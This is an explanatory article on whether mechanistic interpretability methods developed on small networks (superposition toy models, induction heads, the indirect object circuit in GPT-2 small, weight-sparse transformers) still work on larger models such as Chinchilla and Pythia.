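# Whether interpretability techniques validated on small models hold up on frontier models

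## What would it mean for an interpretability technique to hold up on a larger model?

Interpretability research examines a neural network's internal parts to explain what the network computes. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of doing the task, and usually nobody knows what that way is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by breaking the network into pieces, guessing what each piece does and testing the guesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a high bar for success. It says people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

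Much of this work deliberately began on small networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that they found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up, looking for patterns that would also apply to larger ones. Their models had at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96. The safety worries that motivate the research mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models in use at any given time. Whether this approach has worked depends partly on facts about those models and partly on what counts as working.

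### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then reads from these vectors and adds to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

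Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head looks back over the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. The second block, the feed-forward or MLP block, handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The hidden units between the two matrices are the neurons. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer computes

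x′ = x + Attn(X)

x″ = x′ + g(x′W₁)W₂

where x is the residual stream at one position, X is the residual stream at that position and all earlier ones, g is the nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices. After the last layer another matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters. Training determines their values, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt.

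In a transformer of any size, each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final scores are a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks, once one has accounted for a normalisation step. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still treats the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. But an exact sum can still have too many terms to be useful. Ferrando and colleagues expand a toy transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLP blocks, into the four separate paths that information can take through it. Each further layer of the same kind doubles the number of paths, so a stack as deep as GPT-3 would have 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

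One toy network in Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) represents five features in two dimensions and has only fifteen parameters. GPT-2 small, the standard model in early interpretability research on language models, has about 124 million. Open models that academic groups can study often have 7 to 70 billion, about 56 to 560 times as many, and a trillion-parameter model is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. The width of the residual stream grows more slowly than the parameter count, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

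### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as a picture containing a curve or a word being plural. Elhage and colleagues say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they work with three candidates.

Most techniques assume that models represent features linearly, meaning that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The assumption applies only to how features are represented, so a model may still use a very complicated, nonlinear computation to determine whether a feature is present.

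The coordinate axes of the residual stream don't show which directions represent features, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and have a model that behaves identically. Neurons are better candidates, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes their directions special. Some neurons match a feature neatly, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also explains why such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

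Neurons that respond to only one pattern seem to be rare in language models. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

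### Five tests

When someone reports that a technique "scales", the claim could be any of these:

1. The procedure runs. Applied to the larger model, it returns output of the expected form.
2. It finds the same kind of object. If it picked out heads that copy earlier text in a small model, it picks out recognisable counterparts in the large one.
3. Its explanations stay as faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes. Researchers test it by intervention, for example by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.
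4. It beats a baseline, the simpler method that it must outperform to justify its cost.
5. Its cost stays affordable, in computing and in human labour.

Running on a larger model is the easiest test to pass, because transformers of every size are built from the same parts, but it is also the least informative. More faithful explanations tend to take more work to produce and understand. The full list of 2⁹⁶ paths would be a perfectly faithful account of that deep toy transformer, but it would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

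Feature visualisation can run on a larger model and still fail the faithfulness test. The method adjusts an image step by step until a chosen unit of an image classifier responds as strongly as possible, and researchers inspect the image to see what the unit detects. They had tuned the method mostly for one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel automated the choice of the most important settings and got the method to work on a larger classifier, ResNet-50. They then showed people the synthetic images and asked which of two photographs would excite the unit more. The images were some help when the photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's range. With slightly less extreme photographs, people did little better than guessing, so the images told them almost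 nothing about how the unit behaves outside its extremes.

Showing that a technique is less faithful on a larger model requires measuring its faithfulness on both the large model and the small one, and the small-model measurement is easy to forget. Zimmermann and colleagues did not give the harder version of their task to people looking at GoogLeNet, the smaller network, so their result cannot show that size made the explanations worse.

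### Rival predictions

People often expect larger models to be more complicated internally. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, gives three reasons. Components can combine across layers in many more ways as depth and width increase. Superposition may be worse in larger models, because the number of features they store may grow with their capacity. Any one output may also depend on so many heads that crediting particular ones stops making sense. The survey presents the second and third reasons as hypotheses. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with complex systems, where scientists studying something large enough tend to give up on simple mechanisms and describe higher-level patterns. The analogy does not establish the model size at which the trouble should start.

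A second prediction is that as models grow stronger, they might become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, described this with a curve that Evan Hubinger published in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. This dip in the curve became known as the "valley of confused abstractions". Stronger models again have crisper concepts. In the post's example, InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Around human-level performance, interpretability falls again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to us. Hubinger doubted this final fall and thought it might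 come from assuming an unaided human overseer.

The curve deserves little weight, by Olah's own account. Replying to the post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah recalled making the graph for a talk in about 2017, as "a vague intuition". It was based on image models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and models then become easier to understand from AlexNet to InceptionV1. Olah called these observations unsystematic and listed other possible explanations, including that weaker models overfit their data, that later models happen to have less superposition, and that the pattern is peculiar to vision.

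The last possibility matters most for language models. In the same post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the valley exists in language models, because one-layer transformers turned out to be easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found with tiny image models. A commenter there suggests that the number of capabilities researchers can explain might rise with model size while the share they can explain falls, in which case the same model could support both views.

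Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's capacity grows faster than the number of features it represents. More capacity should let a model give features more distinct directions, but a larger model also has more features to represent. Theory does not predict which grows faster, and the answer may depend on training. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly, against what it calls the prevailing expectation. But Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained these with a special module and a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Its technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), extrapolates the trend to a model of 8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a model of that size need not be opaque, but we can infer little from it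 about ordinary models, which are not trained to be interpretable.

### What happened with nine vision models

In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues directly tested the hopeful view. They used nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. For each of 767 units, people saw nine images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. Guessing would give 50% correct.

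People scored about 80% for every model when natural photographs served as the explanation. Neither more parameters nor more data made a practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The 80% score overstates how interpretable all the models are, because the photographs people judged came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, scores dropped sharply.

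The study measured whether people can predict the strongest and weakest responses of single units. It did not examine directions that combine several units, or circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. If larger models represent features as such directions, those features could become clearer or less clear while the result for single units stays flat. The largest model in the study is also smaller than GPT-2 small.

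The task itself is also flawed. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly exciting example images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information. People's accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out what the unit was not about. When scores are measured from those baselines, the order of the two models reverses. The finding that scale made no difference therefore rests on scores that one cannot safely compare between models.

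Other measurements disagree on whether better models have more interpretable units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human judges with an automated score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that better classifiers had less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different automated measures and found that smaller and weaker convolutional networks usually scored lower, which is closer to Olah's curve.

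Colin and colleagues then designed a task that was harder to cheat at. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of candidate feature directions from a model's activations, and asked people to click where in a new image a feature would respond. On a scale where chance is 50, a small vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 80.3 and a larger one of the same kind scored 86, though this is only one pair of models. Four models matched to the larger one in size but trained by other methods scored between 71 and 79.7, and how well a model performed did not predict its score. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task.

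## What did researchers establish on small models, and how?

Small networks are useful for interpretability research because people can check explanations of them. Nobody has a list of the true features of a frontier model, but in a small enough network, experimenters can choose the features themselves or trace a prediction back through the components that affect it.

### More features than dimensions

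Superposition began as a guess about why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built a network that could show whether the trick works at all. Its input x is a list of n numbers. Each number stands for one feature, and its value, from 0 to 1, is how strongly that feature is present. A matrix W squeezes the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again. The output is

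x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of n constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close to x as possible, and errors on important features count for more. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of these directions, so they give the amount by which each feature leaks into the output for every other.

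Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Any overlap between two directions adds to the error, whether the leak is positive or negative, so the best the network can do is give the m most important features a dimension each and drop the rest. The ReLU changes this. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the error is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where I is a feature's importance and the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the failure to rebuild the active feature, and the sum is the false readings elsewhere. Negative leaks now cost nothing, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one.

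Suppose five features are represented in two dimensions by directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.309), and the other pairs are 144° apart (cosine −0.809). Every direction has a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. A feature with value 1 then adds 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to each neighbour's and −1.171 to each of the other two. The outputs are as follows.

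| Active features | Output for each active feature | Output for the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | Neighbours: 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The other two are negative, so 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 1.447 | All 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so 0 | The feature between them: 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. The other two: 0 |

With one active feature the reconstruction is perfect, although the network has only two dimensions for five features. With two neighbours active, both come out about 45% too strong. The last row is much worse: both active features vanish, and the output shows a feature that was never there. (The numbers also suit only a value of exactly 1. A feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.276, so a network that trains on values between 0 and 1 has to compromise.)

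Whether the pentagon helps the network therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently absent with probability S. At S = 0.5, about 84% of the inputs that contain any features contain at least two. At S = 0.9 the figure is 20%, and at S = 0.99 it is 2%. Sparsity matters because, when features are rare, the overlaps almost never add to the network's error.

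When features were always present, the trained network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues also varied the size of the toy model. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, they got much the same picture on a larger scale. When hundreds of equally important features competed for a few dozen dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned but did not make the features any cleaner. This suggests that a larger model won't have room to spare, but only if the supply of useful features is practically unlimited, as the experimenters had arranged here.

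The researchers thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the tidy geometry was partly an artifact of the toy models. Some of them later noted in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) that the toy networks had unlimited fresh data, so the study could not cover networks that overfit. The study did show that gradient descent can produce superposition when features are sparse and dimensions are scarce. The extent to which superposition explains why real neurons respond to several unrelated features is still disputed.

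Overlapping directions also make a network's connections harder to read. In the pentagon, WᵀW links each pair of neighbouring features with a weight of 0.447, although the two are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe such interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. It was their main reason for turning to attribution graphs, which trace the influence of features for one prompt at a time.

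### Induction heads

The toy network has no attention and does not process text. Researchers found induction heads in two-layer transformers that had no MLP blocks and were trained on ordinary text. This made induction heads one of the first mechanisms they could describe completely in a working language model.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the score of "Dursley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" then carries a record that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to a position with that record and copies the token there. This rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. It also explains why, after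 two mentions of Mrs Dursley, models with induction heads get worse at predicting the first mention of Mrs Potter.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the much broader claim that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting better as it reads further into a text, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They examined 34 models, including a series of six that ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

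To do this they needed a definition that would work on the large models, whose weights they could not reverse-engineer, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. They showed the model a random sequence of tokens twice, and counted as an induction head any head that attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. This test works on models of any size, but it does not establish that the heads share the same internal mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has induction heads with a different mechanism, which relies on the earlier token's position rather than its identity.

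In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly during training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning jumped in the same window, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token by itself. With this change, in-context learning also jumped in one-layer models, and it jumped earlier in models with two or more layers.

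Researchers also removed attention heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Removing induction heads also did damage in small models with MLP blocks, but the size of the damage is harder to interpret because attention and MLP blocks interact.

The researchers did no such removals on the large series. Their evidence there was the timing, based on only about 15 snapshots of each model, and some suggestive examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the copying test also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. In a made-up labelling task, where a month followed by a fruit takes the label 1, for example, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

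Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. The main rival explanation is that the jump marks the point at which heads learn to work together. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that form then, and large models, with more heads, have more room for the others. The measure also compares only the 50th token with the 500th, so it misses the first ten tokens, where large models gain most of their advantage. As a result, a two-layer model scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter one. The claim about small models is well supported, but the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was a reasonable extrapolation in 2022.

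Later work has studied both larger and smaller models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to models of up to 3 billion parameters. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer, and proved that training in this setup stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

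### Activation patching and the indirect object circuit

Induction heads are one mechanism that helps with many texts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead started with one task, indirect object identification (IOI), and tried to find every attention head that GPT-2 small uses for it. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

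Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To find out where this preference comes from, they made corrupted prompts that kept the sentence structure but removed the repeated name that indicates the answer. They used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", so that no answer stands out.

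Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with its saved output from the corrupted run. Let everything downstream recompute.
4. See how far the logit difference has fallen. A large fall means that the head was carrying information about the names that the answer depends on.

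A head can affect the output directly or through later heads, and plain patching does not separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues therefore used a refinement they called path patching, which changes only what a head sends along a chosen route, such as straight to the final scores, and leaves the other heads as they were in the original run.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching three heads in the late layers lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. They then found four heads that control where the first three attend, and looked for the heads that feed those four. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

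| Class | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy "John" into the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Send the same signal by matching the earlier pattern |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
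| Name mover heads (3) | The final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | The final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Induction heads copy a token in their original role, but here they pass on the position of the first "John", so knowing what a head usually does is not enough to tell what it does in a new circuit. Nobody knows why the model has negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident in its predictions, to avoid a heavy penalty when it is wrong.

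### Three scores for a circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average activation over corrupted prompts with the same sentence template. This removes information about the names but keeps the grammar. In what follows, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 3.10, or 87% of that.

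A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. Removing the same set of heads K from the circuit C and the model M should then hurt performance equally, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. There are too many sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the test when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst set they could find, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

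Minimality means that no head is superfluous, so removing any given head should make a difference in at least one situation. Every head passed this test, though for some the difference was as little as 1% of the original effect.

Because of the backup heads, one score would not have been enough to judge the circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads began to copy the name instead. That experiment alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, which was better than the full circuit's, but removing whole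 classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

The explanation did yield a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" again instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

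The researchers studied only attention heads and left much of the model unexplained, although performance on the task collapses when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out. Their prompts came from 15 templates. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that write directly to the output, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names at all. Later studies examined how the circuit fares in other models.

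The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and researchers can compare new findings with a known circuit. GPT-2 small scores 79.7% in that paper. This is not comparable to the 99.3% above, which measures only how often one name scored higher than the other.

### Models trained to have simple circuits

Even for one type of sentence, the IOI circuit was still incomplete, and its units were whole attention heads whose inner workings remained partly unexplained. One response is to train models that are easier to trace. OpenAI announced that it had done this with small transformers in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025).

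*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few places and has little opportunity to spread a concept across many of them. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The nodes in that part are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single places where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge between nodes is one nonzero weight.

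One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a neighbouring neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

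Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit for this task has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head turns the average into a yes or no. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. This meets the standard set by Sharkey and colleagues, using knowledge of a mechanism to predict behaviour on new inputs, though only for a very small piece of behaviour.

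Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The counts for the two examples make the circuits look a little simpler than they are. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They also left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the bracket diagram, after checking that a key part of what they omitted was redundant and rescaling what remained to compensate.

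Gao and colleagues did not use activation patching to find the circuits because it detects only what differs between the two prompts of a pair. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, though the model cannot do the task without it. They instead froze each deleted node at its average over the training data. They found that patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. They would prefer a stricter test than their own, one that replaces irrelevant nodes with any value they take in training, but early results suggested this was much harder to pass.

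A weight-sparse transformer takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability, which rules out using the method directly on the largest models. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights cannot make good use of the fastest units on AI chips. On an H100, a widely used chip, the units that multiply dense matrices perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues state that their method cannot feasibly give a full account of a frontier model, and that training an interpretable frontier model from scratch is also out of reach. They found that widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but they could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

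*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* suggests two ways around this problem. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and hope that the same patterns recur in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a trial on a four-layer dense model, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark. A second trial had a weaker effect. They suggest using bridges on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception, so that the sparse model would have less to learn. A forum post with the same title as the paper calls the approach "a very ambitious bet".

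### A testbed with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) took a related approach, limiting the activations but leaving the weights dense. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at any position. The block's output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known vectors.

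The restriction made the neurons much easier to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write a description of each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for one of the same width, so width alone does not explain the gain.

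These circuits are also small. In a story where Jack is hungry and goes looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of the probability it has in the full model. On 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached that level within 50 neurons, and the median was 12 neurons. These counts measure something different from OpenAI's. Korznikov and colleagues explain one prediction at a time in terms of whole neurons, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI explain a task, over many prompts, down to single weights.

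Korznikov and colleagues claim less for their model than OpenAI does for its own, and offer it mainly as a way to test other techniques. They know which vectors each MLP block adds up, so they can check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds them. They gave an SAE exactly the right number of latents and the right number active at once, but its vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the MLP block's output from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE had reconstructed the block's output with an error of about 4%, so even with the right settings, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the vectors the model uses.

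Korznikov and colleagues also used the testbed for a more realistic trial of superposition than the pentagon. They trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block of 8,192. Each sparse neuron was spread mostly across about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The features came from natural language, whereas Elhage and colleagues had made theirs up. But the experimenters still imposed the compression, so the trial shows only that compressing a sparse block into a dense one produces polysemantic neurons. It leaves open whether an ordinary model is a compressed version of a sparser one.

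Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful than OpenAI about scaling up interpretable models. They trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and found that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 reduces performance only slightly if the block is made about 2.3 times as wide. They see this as a route to larger interpretable models. So far they have shown the trend only in five-layer models trained on children's stories, and they acknowledge that models of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or broad world knowledge.

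## Do circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones?

A circuit found in GPT-2 small can reappear in a larger model only in the sense that the larger model has heads of the same kinds and they carry out the same steps. Heads can't be matched by their position, because training starts from random weights and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. For example, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies names, but the head with that number in another model need not do the same.

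### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In the first serious test, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each.

The task was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with a letter from A to D. A model has to work out which answer is right and identify its letter, and the researchers studied only the second part. Smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do the task. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, close to guessing, when it had to give the letter, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%, respectively.

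The existing methods worked on Chinchilla with little change. Because the final scores are still a sum of contributions, Lieberum and colleagues could measure how much each component directly adds to the correct letter's score in a single run. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the positive contributions. They then used activation patching to copy the activations of all 45 from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt's answer.

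The researchers sorted the heads by what they attended to. The most interesting, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads seem to determine which letter that is, by attending to the text of the right answer and carrying that information to the end of the prompt. Each letter comes before its answer text, so the correct letter heads attend to a position that cannot contain information about that text. This differs from how an induction head would work, which would be to look up the answer text and read off a letter stored there.

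Lieberum and colleagues next set out to explain how a correct letter head picks its letter. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can look at. The match between query and key determines how much attention a position gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. They found they could compress the queries and keys of these heads into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts.

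Changing the punctuation or deleting the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, however, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine general information about list position with something specific to the letters A to D.

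The procedures ran on a large model and found recognisable parts, but the explanation was faithful only on prompts close to the original ones. We cannot tell from the study whether the model's size caused this, because no smaller Chinchilla model could do the task. The study also traced only the end of the circuit, and parts of the proposed diagram remained hypotheses.

### The same steps with different heads

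In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits that models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI). The models came from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, with 154 saved snapshots of each. For each task, Tigges and colleagues took the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

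Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, weakened late in training as another replaced it. The model's performance stayed level through these changes.

The steps were more stable, and broadly the same as in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Tigges and colleagues measured each step by disabling the heads responsible and dividing the damage by the damage from disabling every component that could have performed that step. The scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. When a score is only a little above 50%, heads outside the description still account for much of the effect,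 so the models share the general steps more than a complete mechanism.

The details also differ. The 160-million-parameter model does not use duplicate token heads, which the larger ones use. GPT-2 small has negative name movers that lower the score of the right name. Their counterparts in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name, which helps with the task.

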